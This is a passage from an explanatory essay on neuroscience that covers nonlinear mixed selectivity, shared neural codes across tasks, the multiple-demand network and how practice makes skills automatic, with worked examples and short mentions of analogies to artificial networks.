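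The simplest model of how another neuron uses this activity is a linear readout, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and responds if the total exceeds a threshold $\theta$. With four conditions, there are $2^4 = 16$ possible yes-or-no rules. If every input neuron has $\gamma = 0$, the readout can carry out 14 of them. Of these 14, two give the same answer in every condition, four depend on $s$ or $c$ alone, and eight single out one condition from the other three.

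The remaining two are "exactly one is on" and its opposite. To compute the first, the readout must respond when only $s$ is on, so the total weight on $s$ must satisfy $w_s > \theta$. It must also respond when only $c$ is on, so $w_c > \theta$. Together these give $w_s + w_c > 2\theta$. But the readout must not respond when neither is on, so $\theta \geq 0$, or when both are on, so $w_s + w_c \leq \theta$. No weights meet all four conditions. Adding thousands more neurons of the same kind would not help, because a weighted sum of their responses is still a weighted sum of $s$ and $c$.

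One neuron that responds to the product $sc$ solves the problem. With weights of 1, 1 and −2, the readout computes $s + c - 2sc$, which is the correct answer in every row of the table. The same three neurons can produce any of the 16 rules. If $f_{sc}$ is the desired answer in each condition, then

$$f = f_{00} + (f_{10} - f_{00})\,s + (f_{01} - f_{00})\,c + (f_{11} - f_{10} - f_{01} + f_{00})\,sc$$

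Miller and Fusi (2013) describe a task in which pictures A and B each have a partner. A readout must respond when a picture appears with its own partner, but not when the partners are swapped. Neurons that each represent one picture cannot support this, but adding one neuron that distinguishes the partners only after picture A makes it possible. Recordings from that neuron would show its tuning changing with context, as adaptive coding predicts, even though its wiring and the readout's weights could both stay fixed.

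### Counting what a population can do

The four conditions can also be drawn as points in a space with one axis for each neuron. With only an $s$ neuron and a $c$ neuron, they form the corners of a square, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. The product neuron lifts one corner out of the square's plane, so a single plane can then separate any group of corners from the rest. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains that the number of divisions available to a linear readout grows exponentially with dimensionality, the number of coordinates needed to specify all the points.

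Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013) measured dimensionality in recordings of 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two pictures in sequence and had to remember them and their order. In one task it then judged whether a new sequence matched, and in the other it looked at the pictures again in the original order. Four pictures without repetition give 12 sequences, so the two tasks produced 24 conditions, which about 16.8 million possible yes-or-no rules could divide.

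The researchers trained linear readouts on many arbitrary divisions of the conditions and estimated the dimensionality from the number that succeeded. If every neuron only added up the effects of the task, the first picture and the second picture, the dimensionality could not exceed 8, with one dimension for overall activity, one for the task and three for each picture. The recorded population came close to the maximum of 24. Information about individual aspects of the task was also spread widely across the population. When the researchers removed every neuron's overall preference for an aspect, they could still decode that aspect from the neurons' responses to combinations of aspects.

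Dimensionality fell sharply on trials in which the monkeys made mistakes. The nonlinear part of the response weakened, but the neurons still encoded the identity of the pictures, so the monkeys had not simply forgotten them. This links the mixing to behavior but does not show that it causes correct choices, since a lapse of attention could disrupt both the mixing and the choices.

An experiment makes a general lapse a less likely explanation, at least in mice. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, mice ran through a virtual maze in which the rewarded direction depended on a combination of a remembered cue and a current one, with the same logic as "exactly one is on". Each cell in the retrosplenial cortex, toward the back of the brain, carried 86% less information about this combination on error trials. Yet the mice completed those trials with similar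 timing, and the errors were scattered among correct trials.

Nonlinear mixing also occurs outside the prefrontal cortex. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* finds it in parietal neurons of monkeys whose task did not use the combinations, and argues that mixing protects information against noise even when the task does not require it. A region that contains mixed neurons therefore does not necessarily serve flexible behavior.

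### The cost of mixing

Mixed responses let a readout learn more rules, but they can make it harder to apply a rule in a new situation. Suppose the product neuron in the example fires at strength $g$ when both $s$ and $c$ are on, while the other two neurons fire at strength 1. An animal learns to respond whenever $s$ is on, but only practices with $c$ on. During practice, the $s$ neuron and the product neuron both fire only when the animal should respond, so a simple learner weights each in proportion to its firing strength, giving the $s$ neuron a weight of 1 and the product neuron a weight of $g$. The weighted total is 0 when $s$ is off and $1 + g^2$ when it is on, and the learner sets its threshold halfway between them.

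When $c$ turns off, the product neuron stops firing and the total for $s$ drops to 1. The animal responds correctly only if 1 exceeds the threshold of $(1 + g^2)/2$, which requires $g$ to be less than 1. But a weak product neuron is a problem for the other kind of rule, because to compute "exactly one is on", the readout has to multiply the weak signal by $-2/g$, which also multiplies its noise. If each neuron has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the readout's noise has variance $\sigma^2(2 + 4/g^2)$.

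| Strength of product neuron ($g$) | Threshold after practice with $c$ on | Does the rule carry over to $c$ off? | Noise variance for "exactly one is on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.52 | yes | $102\sigma^2$ |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | yes | $18\sigma^2$ |
| 2 | 2.5 | no | $3\sigma^2$ |

Mixing is a matter of degree. A population with moderate mixing can support every rule and still generalize a simple one to new conditions, but the readout for complicated rules is noisier.

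Monkey neurons seem to use such a compromise. In 2020 Silvia Bernardi and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus, prefrontal cortex and anterior cingulate cortex while monkeys learned which button action each of four pictures required and whether a reward would follow. Periodically, all the associations changed at once without a signal, so the monkeys had to work out which of two contexts applied. The researchers trained a decoder to identify the context from some conditions and tested it on others. It succeeded in all three regions, which means that the neurons represented context in much the same way across conditions. Many of the 35 ways of splitting the eight conditions (four pictures in two contexts) into equal halves could also be decoded from the same populations, so the code was high-dimensional even though it generalized.

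Learning can make prefrontal neurons represent context in a way that generalizes across stimuli. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, the color of a stimulus indicated the context, and each of two sets of stimuli had its own pair of colors. Early in learning, neurons' context preferences in the two sets were not reliably correlated (correlation −0.15). By the end, the correlation was 0.37, and a decoder trained to identify the context in one set also worked on the other. Two colors that indicated the same context, such as blue and pink, had come to evoke more similar activity, although the colors themselves were not alike.

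### Reusing parts of one task in another

Bernardi's experiment tested whether one variable keeps the same code within a task. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) tested whether several tasks reuse the same codes. They trained two monkeys on three tasks that shared components. The stimuli varied in color between red and green, and in shape between two forms called a bunny and a tee. The monkeys answered by looking at one of four corners.

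| Task | What the monkey judged | Where it looked |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | shape | upper left or lower right |
| C1 | color | upper left or lower right |
| C2 | color | upper right or lower left |

C1 therefore combines the judgment from C2 with the eye movements from S1. The researchers recorded 1,081 neurons in five brain regions, 480 of them in the lateral prefrontal cortex. They looked for *subspaces*, patterns across many neurons that carry one piece of information. For example, a subspace for color is a weighted combination of the neurons' activity that is high for red and low for green.

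A decoder trained to tell red from green using prefrontal activity during C2 also worked during C1, and one trained during C1 worked during C2. Because the two tasks required different eye movements, the decoders could not have relied on the movement. Another decoder, trained on the movements in S1, also worked in C1. During C1, the movement signal appeared about 60 milliseconds after the color signal, and the strength of the color signal on a trial predicted the movement signal that followed. The color signal predicted movement toward the corners used in C1, but not toward those used in C2.

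Tafazoli and colleagues also found that single neurons in all five regions had mixed selectivity. Such neurons can still form shared subspaces, because a weighted sum of their activity can be stable even though each cell responds to several things. The sharing was strongest in the prefrontal cortex. Color codes carried over between tasks only weakly and later in parietal cortex, the frontal eye fields and the temporal lobe, and did not carry over in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. The movement code carried over in all five regions.

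The monkeys had no cue for which task was in effect and had to learn it from rewards. As they learned that the relevant feature had switched from shape to color, accuracy in decoding color from the prefrontal cortex rose from 64% to 69%, and accuracy in decoding shape fell from 53% to 49%, where 50% is chance. These changes were correlated with the strength of the prefrontal signal for the current task. The task signal seems to amplify the code for the relevant feature and weaken the code for the other, much as the routing account of the MD network proposes, but the correlation does not show that the signal causes these changes.

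When tasks share neural codes, what an animal learns about color in one task can interfere with another. Tafazoli and colleagues had expected that months of training might produce a separate code for each task, but the neurons kept the shared codes and reduced interference by representing irrelevant information more weakly. Sharing may speed up the learning of new tasks, but the experiment did not test this, and it covered only three tasks with very similar structure.

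People can carry out a new combination of familiar instructions correctly on the first attempt. *Cognitive Control* describes experiments that combined a fixed set of stimuli, rules and responses into many different tasks. Decoders trained to identify one of these components from lateral prefrontal activity during practiced tasks could also identify it during new ones. This is the closest human evidence to the monkey result, although the decoders used data from voxels rather than neurons.

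### Rules for sight and sound

A region can be called domain-general for several reasons. *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules* (Jackson, Rich and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes regions that merely become active in many tasks from regions whose activity contains information about each task. In the second kind of region, the same cells might carry the information for different tasks, or each task might have separate cells. Shared cells might use one code for all tasks or a different code for each.

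Jackson and colleagues scanned 32 people as they either heard four tones and picked the highest or saw four lines and picked the shortest. Participants reported its position by pressing one of four buttons. One of two rules, the same for tones and lines, determined which button stood for which position. The researchers trained classifiers to tell the two rules apart from activity in the MD regions. Chance accuracy was 50%.

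| Training data | Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| visual rules | visual rules | 58.4% |
| auditory rules | auditory rules | 57.4% |
| visual rules | auditory rules | 48.4% |
| auditory rules | visual rules | 51.1% |

The MD regions contained information about the rule for both senses, but a classifier trained on one sense did not work on the other. The statistics favored a true absence of transfer over a failure to detect it, though an additional check in one direction was inconclusive. The same method did detect transfer in the motor cortex, where a classifier for finger movements worked across the two senses.

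The researchers also compared the 10% of voxels that contributed most to each classification. The two sets shared 33.4% of their voxels, compared with 26.9% expected by chance. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the network uses overlapping resources for both senses, but that its code also reflects which sense is involved. The overlap is real but small, and it could equally come from two groups of neurons in the same voxel or from one group that serves both senses.

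This result seems to conflict with the finding that codes transferred in monkeys and in people following new instructions. One difference is that those experiments kept the component, such as an object's color, the same, while Jackson and colleagues changed what the rule applied to. A rule that the brain stores together with its stimuli would transfer to new combinations of those stimuli but not from tones to lines.

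### Flexible cells or a mosaic of specialists

Tamber-Rosenau, Newton and Marois (2024), in *Flexible encoding of multiple task dimensions in human cerebral cortex*, argue that the MD network is general because it contains adjacent specialized populations. They compared pairs of tasks that differed in the mental process (choosing a response or withholding one), the kind of information (an object's location or its shape), or the senses and movements involved (seeing and pressing a button, or hearing and speaking). Earlier studies had taken MD activation as a sign that a region serves both tasks in such a pair. Tamber-Rosenau and colleagues removed differences in each region's average activity, then trained classifiers to tell the two tasks apart within that region.

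In every MD region, the classifier detected at least one kind of difference. Areas where it detected all three kinds clustered in and around the MD network, which contained 55.2% of their surface area. If the same cells in a region did the same thing in both tasks, its patterns would not differ in these ways, so Tamber-Rosenau and colleagues describe the regions as mosaics of populations with different biases.

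The argument rules out cells whose activity doesn't depend on the task, but the activity of adaptive cells does. If the network represents the current task at all, its pattern of activity must differ between tasks, whether its cells are specialized or adaptive. Tamber-Rosenau and colleagues respond that the patterns stayed stable across scanning runs lasting hours, and that a bias this stable counts as specialization. They accept that adaptive coding may be built on top of these biases. By that definition, a neuron with a fixed response to the product $sc$ is also specialized, so part of the disagreement is about what "specialized" means. The scans do show that preferences cluster in space to some extent, because preferences scattered at random among a million cells would mostly cancel out within a voxel.

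Shashidhara and colleagues looked for signs of nonlinear mixing directly, by reanalyzing the scans in which Assem and colleagues had compared three control tasks. Each task used pictures of faces in some blocks and buildings in others. The researchers measured how much the activity pattern changed with the task ($D_{\text{task}}$), the type of picture ($D_{\text{picture}}$) or both ($D_{\text{both}}$), and computed

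$$\frac{D_{\text{both}}}{D_{\text{task}} + D_{\text{picture}}}$$

This ratio is 1 if each point of cortex adds the effects of task and picture, and 0.5 if each combination has an unrelated pattern, which makes all three distances equal. The measured ratio was at least 0.95 in every network. In simulations, the values for the core MD regions matched a mixture in which about 90% of the points were additive.

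The strong nonlinear mixing in the monkey recordings had suggested a lower value. But when thousands of neurons that prefer different combinations share one point of the scan, their preferences average out and leave a nearly additive signal. The result therefore puts a limit on how much neurons with the same preferred combination can be clustered together, but shows little about what single neurons do.

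The data match the monkey recordings better in another respect, the relative effects of task and stimulus. The core MD regions distinguished the three tasks more strongly than any other network did, but distinguished faces from buildings only weakly. In earlier monkey recordings, successive stages of a task produced almost unrelated patterns of frontal activity, and details of the stimulus changed these patterns only slightly. Some of the difference between the human tasks may reflect their difficulty, since participants withheld the response on fewer than half of the trials where they were supposed to.

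### When the information arrives

fMRI is too slow to show the order in which a region receives information within a trial. Karimi-Rouzbahani, Rich and Woolgar (2026), in *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network*, combined it with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields of brain activity outside the head every few milliseconds but locates their sources poorly. The researchers gave both groups the same task. One of four positions lit up, two on the left and two on the right, and a colored square showed which of two rules linked positions to buttons. To combine the methods, they looked for moments in the MEG data when the pattern of similarities between conditions matched the pattern in a given fMRI region.

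Early visual cortex distinguished left from right much better than it distinguished the two nearby positions on the same side. The MD regions distinguished the nearby positions better, although the difference was statistically clear only in the lateral frontal region. The network thus gave more weight to the harder distinction, which the task also required. Information about the rule appeared in every MD region about 700 milliseconds after the stimulus. It peaked 285 to 385 milliseconds before the button press in the MD regions and only 130 milliseconds before it in early visual cortex. This order fits a signal that travels from the MD network back to visual cortex.

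Regions in the lateral frontal and parietal cortex shifted from the easy distinction to the hard one as the response approached, while the anterior cingulate and the region near the insula had weaker, steadier signals. This difference is consistent with the proposal to divide the MD network into a system that adjusts control from moment to moment and one that maintains it. The timings come from averages over two different groups of people, with no estimate of uncertainty, so small timing differences between regions mean little.

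In other experiments, when people made mistakes on tasks like this one, activity in the MD regions corresponded to the wrong answer. Magnetic pulses over the right lateral prefrontal cortex have also changed how strongly the rest of the network represents task-relevant information, which is better evidence than any of the decoding results that this region influences the others.

### Flexibility without search

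In the worked example, the readout $s + c - 2sc$ computes the answer from the current stimulus and rule in a single pass, without generating or comparing alternatives, so the example involves none of the internal search that defines an optimizer. Rich mixing multiplies the number of rules that such a readout could learn, but it learns them through weight changes over many trials.

The monkeys that had to discover which task was in effect came closer to searching. The two possible tasks used the same eye movements, and over tens of trials the monkeys' prefrontal activity shifted toward the correct task as they received rewards. However, this shift could result from a simple process in which each reward strengthens the active task signal and each failure weakens it. The monkeys were also choosing between tasks they already knew.

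Evidence of search would require more, such as recordings of prefrontal activity that represents several possible actions in turn before the animal chooses one, with some estimate of how well each would turn out. A high-dimensional code would help keep each action linked to its estimate, but it would be just as useful to an animal that applies one learned rule after another and never considers an alternative.

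## How practice moves a skill away from the control network

The monkeys in the three-task experiment had months of training, but they still had to work out from rewards which task was in effect. Many human skills develop under steadier conditions, with the same stimulus requiring the same action for years. A new driver needs full concentration to steer and brake, while an experienced one can hold a conversation while driving. Psychologists call the effortful mode *controlled processing* and the practiced one *automatic processing*. Controlled processing is flexible, has limited capacity and handles new tasks, so it probably depends on the MD network. If so, practice should reduce the network's role in a task.

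### Searching for letters and digits

In the experiments in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing* (Shiffrin and Schneider, 1977), people memorized one to four characters at the start of each trial. They then watched a rapid series of twenty frames, each with one to four characters, and reported whether any of the memorized characters had appeared. A memorized character appeared in half of the trials.

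With *consistent mapping*, the characters to find (targets) were never used as characters to ignore (distractors). With *varied mapping*, a character could be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next. The table shows two successive trials of each kind.

| Mapping | Trial | Characters to find | Characters to ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 1 | 7, 4, 8, 1 | K, G, J, C, M |
| Consistent | 2 | 2, 5, 8, 3 | C, H, F, L, D |
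| Varied | 1 | M, J, D, G | C, F, H, K, L |
| Varied | 2 | C, J, K, H | L, G, D, F, M |

In the varied trials, D, G and M are targets first and distractors next, while C, H and K change in the other direction.

With varied mapping, people missed more targets as the list or the frames held more characters, but with consistent mapping the number of characters made almost no difference. Every consistent condition was easier than the easiest varied one.

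Shiffrin and Schneider explain the results in the varied condition by a serial search. The person compares every character in the frame with one item on the list, then moves to the next item, and stops at a match. For a list of $M$ items and a frame of $F$ characters, a frame without a target requires $M \times F$ comparisons. If each comparison took 40 milliseconds, for example, four items and two characters would require 320 milliseconds, so a frame shown for only 200 milliseconds would disappear before the search ended.

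Reaction times support this explanation. *Schneider and Shiffrin (1977)*, Hambrick's (1998) summary of the first experiments, reports that when people searched a single frame under varied mapping, their reaction times rose linearly with load, and more steeply when there was no target. A search that checks characters one at a time and stops at the target would produce this pattern, because on average it ends sooner when there is a target. With consistent mapping, reaction times barely rose with load, as if people checked all the characters at once.

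Controlled search in this sense is not the search that defines an optimizer, because the person only checks characters against a list.

### Why consistency is the condition

The consistent trials in the first experiments had another advantage over the varied ones, because people looked for digits among letters, or the reverse, and had known these categories since childhood. To remove this advantage, Shiffrin and Schneider trained four new people with consonants only. Two of them always looked for letters from the first half of the alphabet among letters from the second half, and the other two did the reverse. The list had four letters, and each frame showed two letters for 200 milliseconds.

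Over 1,500 trials, the share of targets that people detected rose from just over 50% to about 90%, and false alarms fell from about 12% to 3%. People reported silently repeating the list for roughly the first 600 trials, but later they only glanced at it. When the researchers shortened the frames to 120 milliseconds, people still detected about 82% of targets after 600 more trials. Shiffrin and Schneider estimate that a controlled search would have needed 600 to 800 milliseconds per frame to do as well.

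Then the researchers swapped the two halves of the alphabet. Detection fell well below its level on the first day, when people had no practice. They had originally needed about 900 trials to reach 90% detection, and they needed about 2,100 to get back there.

The drop was even larger for four people who had done roughly 20,000 trials with digits and letters in earlier experiments. On trials with two targets, they detected both about 80% of the time before the swap and about 20% afterwards. All four had predicted that the swap would make no difference. After another 30 blocks of practice, the researchers still saw no sign that automatic detection was returning, so knowing the difference between digits and letters was evidently not enough to produce it. When the same people did varied-mapping trials, switching from one kind of character to the other had almost no effect.

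A further experiment kept the grouping of letters consistent but varied each group's role. Four people saw eight consonants divided into two fixed groups of four. On each trial, one group, chosen at random, supplied the targets and the other supplied the distractors. They learned the groups, and searching for four letters became as accurate as searching for two. But they were still using controlled search after 24 sessions, and automatic detection developed only when the researchers kept each group in the same role.

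Shiffrin and Schneider propose that people learn an attention response to each target character, which then draws attention without any search. This helps if the character is always a target but hurts on trials where it is a distractor. In another experiment, people missed a real target because a former target appeared elsewhere, in a position they were supposed to ignore.

A simple model shows how the two kinds of practice diverge. Let $w$ be the strength with which a character attracts attention, from −1 (people suppress it) to 1 (it attracts attention fully). After each trial, $w$ moves a small fraction $\eta$ of the way toward 1 if the character was a target and toward −1 if it was a distractor. If the character is a target in a proportion $p$ of trials, $w$ settles on average at

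$$p \cdot 1 + (1 - p) \cdot (-1) = 2p - 1.$$

With consistent mapping, $p = 1$ for targets and the strength approaches 1. With varied mapping, $p$ is about one half and the strength stays near 0 however long people practice. After a reversal, the new targets start near −1 instead of 0, so learning takes longer. The model predicts that reaching 90% of full strength takes 1.3 times as many trials from −1 as from 0, but people needed about 2.3 times as many. Distractors may explain part of the difference. Shiffrin and Schneider argue that people store what they attend to, so a distractor that keeps drawing attention could also slow the learning of new targets.

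In this theory, the same stimulus can trigger different responses in different contexts. A red light can make a driver brake and a pedestrian stop walking, because the surrounding situation is part of what triggers the response. Practice therefore has to be consistent only within a context. Hambrick adds that training can automate only the consistent parts of a task. A taxi driver can automate braking but not the choice of route, which changes with each passenger.

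### Control regions during practice

These experiments did not include brain scans, so they cannot show which regions become less active with practice. In 2005, Jason Chein and Schneider pooled imaging studies and reported that practice reduced activity in frontal and parietal control regions across different kinds of tasks. They argued that these regions form a general network for learning. Patel, Spreng and Turner (2013) later pooled 38 studies of healthy young adults who trained on cognitive or motor skills. Activity fell reliably in the lateral prefrontal cortex, the left inferior parietal lobule and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, all of which contain parts of the MD network.

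A fall in activity in control regions does not show that the rest of the brain can work without them. Bassett, Yang and colleagues (2015), in *Learning-induced autonomy of sensorimotor systems*, looked for this independence in the connections between regions. They scanned people who spent six weeks learning to produce sequences of movements from visual cues. For each short stretch of the scan, they grouped regions whose signals rose and fell together, then measured how often regions from different systems ended up in the same group. As people learned, the visual and motor systems became more independent. People whose frontal and cingulate control regions disengaged more also learned faster on other days. This fits the idea that control regions help to build the skill and then disengage, but the disengagement could also be a result of faster learning, since faster learners may need less control.

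In 2026 Patrick Cox, Maximilian Riesenhuber and colleagues reported evidence about which parts of the brain handle a skill after practice. According to Neuroscience News' *True Brain Multitasking Is Possible*, people used an app to learn to sort pictures of cars into two arbitrary categories. The cars were computer-generated blends that differed only slightly. The researchers scanned people's brains after about four hours of practice, and again after about 16 more hours spread over one or two months. By the second scan, each person had done more than 30,000 trials.

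Brain regions respond less when something repeats, and the scans used this effect. When two pairs of cars differ equally in shape, a region that responds strongly to the pair from different categories but weakly to the pair from the same category distinguishes categories, not only shapes. Visual areas on the underside of the brain distinguished only shapes at first, but after the long training they distinguished categories too. Their signals also became less correlated with those of the prefrontal cortex and more correlated with those of regions that produce movements. Lehigh University's *The Brain's Shortcut to Mastering New Skills* adds that scalp recordings of electrical activity showed a category signal less than 200 milliseconds after the picture appeared, which is early for a signal that has to travel through the prefrontal cortex.

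People also sorted cars while they watched for colored disks at the edge of the screen. Those whose visual areas had disconnected more from the prefrontal cortex improved more at sorting during this double task.

The design avoids a weakness of most research on expertise, including much of the work on the face area, which compares experts with novices and so cannot show what the experts' brains were like before they trained. But the sample may be very small. Particle.news' *Extensive Practice Rewires the Brain to Run Learned Tasks Without Frontal Control* (2026) reports 11 adults, and a correlation across so few people can easily arise by chance. Lehigh University's account also describes the prefrontal cortex as no longer required for the sorting, which the scans cannot establish. Magnetic pulses over the prefrontal cortex would be a better test, because if the claim is right, they should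 disrupt sorting after four hours of practice but not after twenty.

### Faster, more distinct or less active

The fMRI signal from a control region can weaken after practice even if the region keeps doing the same work. The signal adds up activity over several seconds, so neurons that finish a task in half the time produce a weaker signal. Dux, Tombu and colleagues (2009), in *Training improves multitasking performance by increasing the speed of information processing in human prefrontal cortex*, attribute the benefit of practice to faster processing. On their account, two tasks still pass through the prefrontal cortex, but each occupies it for less time, so they delay each other less when they compete.

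Garner and Dux (2015), in *Training conquers multitasking costs by dividing task representations in the frontoparietal-subcortical system*, found another change inside the control network. They scanned 100 people who did a task with pictures, a task with tones, or both at once. Some then practiced the tasks together over several days, while an active control group trained on a visual-spatial task. After training, the activity patterns for the two tasks in frontal, parietal and subcortical regions had become more distinct. The University of Queensland (2015) reports that this happened only in the group that practiced multitasking, and that people whose patterns separated more also improved more.

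This complicates the idea that a practiced skill leaves the control network. If the network had dropped out completely, its activity should have carried less information about which task was under way, but it carried more. Garner and Dux's volunteers practiced two tasks at once for a few days, while Cox's practiced one task alone for weeks. The separation between the tasks' patterns could be an early stage before a skill moves to other regions, or it could result specifically from practicing two tasks together. A trial listed on TrialX is designed to test part of this by comparing how the patterns change in the lateral prefrontal cortex when one group practices two tasks together and another practices them separately the same number of times.

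The limit on doing two things at once may involve the putamen, a structure deep in the brain, as well as the frontal and parietal cortex. In *Cognitive Capacity Limits Are Remediated by Practice-Induced Plasticity between the Putamen and Pre-Supplementary Motor Area*, Garner, Garrido and Dux (2020) modeled the connections between brain regions in 100 people. They traced at least part of the limit, and of the improvement with practice, to communication between the putamen and the pre-supplementary motor area, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe that helps to prepare movements.

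Recent experiments also disagree about whether practice reduces control activity. In *Intensive task-switching training and single-task training differentially affect behavioral and neural manifestations of cognitive control in children*, children who practiced switching between tasks showed a larger drop in left dorsolateral prefrontal activity than children who did not train. Their parietal activity also fell, but the drop did not reliably differ from that in the untrained group. Many studies of practice have no untrained group, so some of the reductions they report may come from familiarity with the scanner and the task.

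In contrast, *Cortical activity and functional organisation during ocular pursuit is affected by concurrent upper limb movement* found that after about six minutes of practice at following a moving object with the eyes and hand together, people showed more prefrontal and parietal activity when they followed it with the eyes alone. The short practice alone does not explain this result, because *Effect of Motor Imagery on Serial Reaction Time Task Performance in Healthy Adults* cites a meta-analysis of motor learning in which prefrontal activity fell consistently across different lengths of practice, including sessions of an hour or less.

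The kind of practice may explain more of the disagreement than its length. *The Pattern and Loci of Training-Induced Brain Changes in Healthy Older Adults Are Predicted by the Nature of the Intervention* compared several training programs. Among people who had repeated a single task, those who ended up faster had less activity in the right inferior and middle frontal gyri (the correlation between activity and response time was 0.56). Among people who had practiced dividing attention between two tasks in varying proportions, those whose performance dropped less when doing both tasks had more activity near the front of the frontal lobe (the correlation between activity and the drop was −0.55). Repetition allowed people to rely less on frontal control, while training that kept changing the balance between tasks seems to have improved their use of it. This resembles the contrast between consistent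 and varied mapping, but the groups were small and the correlations do not establish what caused the improvement.

### Sharing learned parts or keeping them apart

Sebastian Musslick, Jonathan Cohen and colleagues explain why the brain must separate two tasks to do them at once. Tasks that use the same internal representation are quicker to learn, because practice on one also improves the other. But people can use a shared representation for only one task at a time without confusion. Separate representations allow people to do both tasks together, but they have to learn the common part twice.

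The collision can occur even when two tasks seem to have nothing in common. Suppose a person sees the word "green" in red ink and has to name the ink color aloud while pressing a key that stands for the word. One task links a color to speech, and the other links a word to a finger movement. But the written word also has a strong pathway to speech, as in the Stroop test. When the person attends to the word to press the key, "green" also becomes active in the speech system, where it competes with "red". To avoid this, the person would have to practice the key-pressing task enough to build a representation of the word that connects only to the fingers.

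The cost of separation depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose that learning the common part takes $a$ trials and learning what is specific to each task takes $b$. For $k$ tasks,

$$\text{shared} = a + kb, \qquad \text{separate} = k(a + b).$$

With $a = 500$, $b = 100$ and three tasks, the shared arrangement takes 800 trials and the separate one takes 1,800. The difference, $(k-1)a$, grows with each new task. It makes sense to share at first and later separate only the tasks that people often need to do together.

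This account helps explain why months of training did not separate the monkeys' codes for color. The monkeys did one task at a time, so they gained nothing from being able to do two at once. Garner and Dux's volunteers practiced two tasks together, and their representations separated.

The account also predicts that separation should make a skill narrower. *Dynamic, continuous multitasking training leads to task-specific improvements but does not transfer across action selection tasks* reports that people improved at what they practiced but not at other multitasking tests. Conversely, *Stimulating prefrontal cortex facilitates training transfer by increasing representational overlap* reports that electrical stimulation of the prefrontal cortex during training increased the overlap between representations and helped the gains carry over to a different task. The stimulation result is more informative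 because a failure to transfer can have many causes.

### When a skill pays for itself

Whether it is worth building a separate skill depends on how often a person will use it. Suppose a task takes 2 seconds with deliberate control and 0.5 seconds after practice, and that building the skill takes 600 seconds. If $d$ is the deliberate time, $s$ the practiced time and $B$ the time spent building the skill, the skill breaks even after

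$$N = \frac{B}{d - s} = \frac{600}{2 - 0.5} = 400 \text{ uses}.$$

| Number of uses | Deliberate control | Skill, including practice |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 seconds | 650 seconds |
| 400 | 800 seconds | 800 seconds |
| 2,000 | 4,000 seconds | 1,600 seconds |

Real skills can take far longer to learn. The second stage of training in the car experiment took about 16 hours, or 57,600 seconds. If it saved 1.5 seconds per car, it would break even after 38,400 cars. That much repetition is reasonable for a radiologist or an airport screener but not for most people. The calculation leaves out the benefit of being able to do something else at the same time, which lowers the break-even point. It also counts all practice time as lost, but people often practice on tasks they need to do anyway, as when a child learns to read by reading stories. The same comparison applies to an artificial network,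 which can either learn an answer during training or work it out each time.

Practice takes more time than it saves if the mapping changes before the 400th use. A later change also loses time, because the old skill interferes with the new one. If relearning takes 2.3 times as long as the original learning, as it did for the letters, the 600 seconds of practice become 1,400, and the new skill needs about 933 uses to save that much time. Until then, a person may do worse than someone who never practiced, because the old targets keep drawing attention. Under varied mapping, practice never saves as much time as it takes, because it does not reduce the time per use toward 0.5 seconds.

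Giving two tasks separate copies of a shared representation takes extra practice, which saves time overall only if the person needs both tasks at once often enough. Suppose two practiced tasks take half a second each, and separating them requires 500 extra practice trials of 2 seconds each, or 1,000 seconds. Doing both at once saves half a second, so the person recovers the practice time only after needing both tasks at the same moment 2,000 times. If the two tasks rarely coincide, keeping the shared representation and doing one task after the other takes less time overall.

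## Where specialization in the brain comes from

Practice can shift a skill from one set of regions to another within weeks, but the regions themselves lie in roughly the same places in almost everyone. Nearly every adult has a face region in the fusiform gyrus, and nearly every reader has a region for written words close to it. Genes could produce this regularity, and so could experiences that almost all people share. If genes lay out the face region in advance, it corresponds to a part of an artificial network that an engineer designed, but if it forms because a child sees many faces, it corresponds to a division of labor that emerges during training.

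### Evolution and learning within one life

Evolution shapes the brain by selecting genomes, while learning shapes it by changing the connections between neurons within one lifetime. Learning does not change the genome that parents pass on, so the children of good readers still have to learn to read.

The genome is far too small to list the brain's connections one by one. It has about 3 billion positions, each with one of four letters, so it holds at most 6 billion bits. The brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections, so even one bit per connection would require more than 10,000 times as much information as the genome contains.

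Genes can set rules for growth, and *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (Arcaro and Livingstone, 2024) reviews how this works in the cortex. The activity of genes such as *Emx2* and *Pax6* varies gradually across the developing cortex, and these gradients help position the visual, auditory and motor areas. Other gradients lay out maps inside each area, so that neighboring neurons in visual cortex respond to neighboring points in the field of view. Spontaneous neural activity refines the maps before birth. Newborn macaques already have such maps throughout the visual system, but not yet face patches.

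The function of a cortical area also depends on the input it receives. When researchers redirected fibers from the eye to the auditory part of the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex, the auditory cortex processed visual input using its existing layout.

Hubinger and colleagues treat these two processes as one in their evolution analogy. In another reading, evolution is like an engineer who chooses a design and a learning rule, and childhood is like the training run. Evolution would then be closer to what they call a meta-optimizer, a process that searches for good training procedures. Neither reading fits exactly, because evolution selected for offspring, and good learning was only one means to that end.

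### Reading, which evolution could not prepare for

The *visual word form area* is a patch on the underside of the left hemisphere that responds strongly to written words. People have written for only about 5,000 years, and for most of that time few could read, so a region for reading could not have evolved. Arcaro and Livingstone note that literate people have a specialized region for text and illiterate people do not. Young monkeys that learned to tell human symbols apart also developed regions for those symbols, in consistent places. Children who played Pokémon extensively developed regions that respond selectively to its characters.

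Experience can therefore create a specialized region, but it does not explain why the word region lies in nearly the same place in readers everywhere. One possible explanation is the connections the tissue has before a person learns to read. Li, Osher and colleagues (2020), in *Innate connectivity patterns drive the development of the visual word form area*, examined scans of babies less than a week old. The signal in the future word area correlated more strongly with the signal in language regions than signals in adjacent visual regions did. Like the word area, those adjacent regions favor the center of gaze, where people see fine detail such as letters, so a preference for fine detail cannot explain the difference. Correlated signals do not prove a direct connection, but at that age they cannot result from reading.

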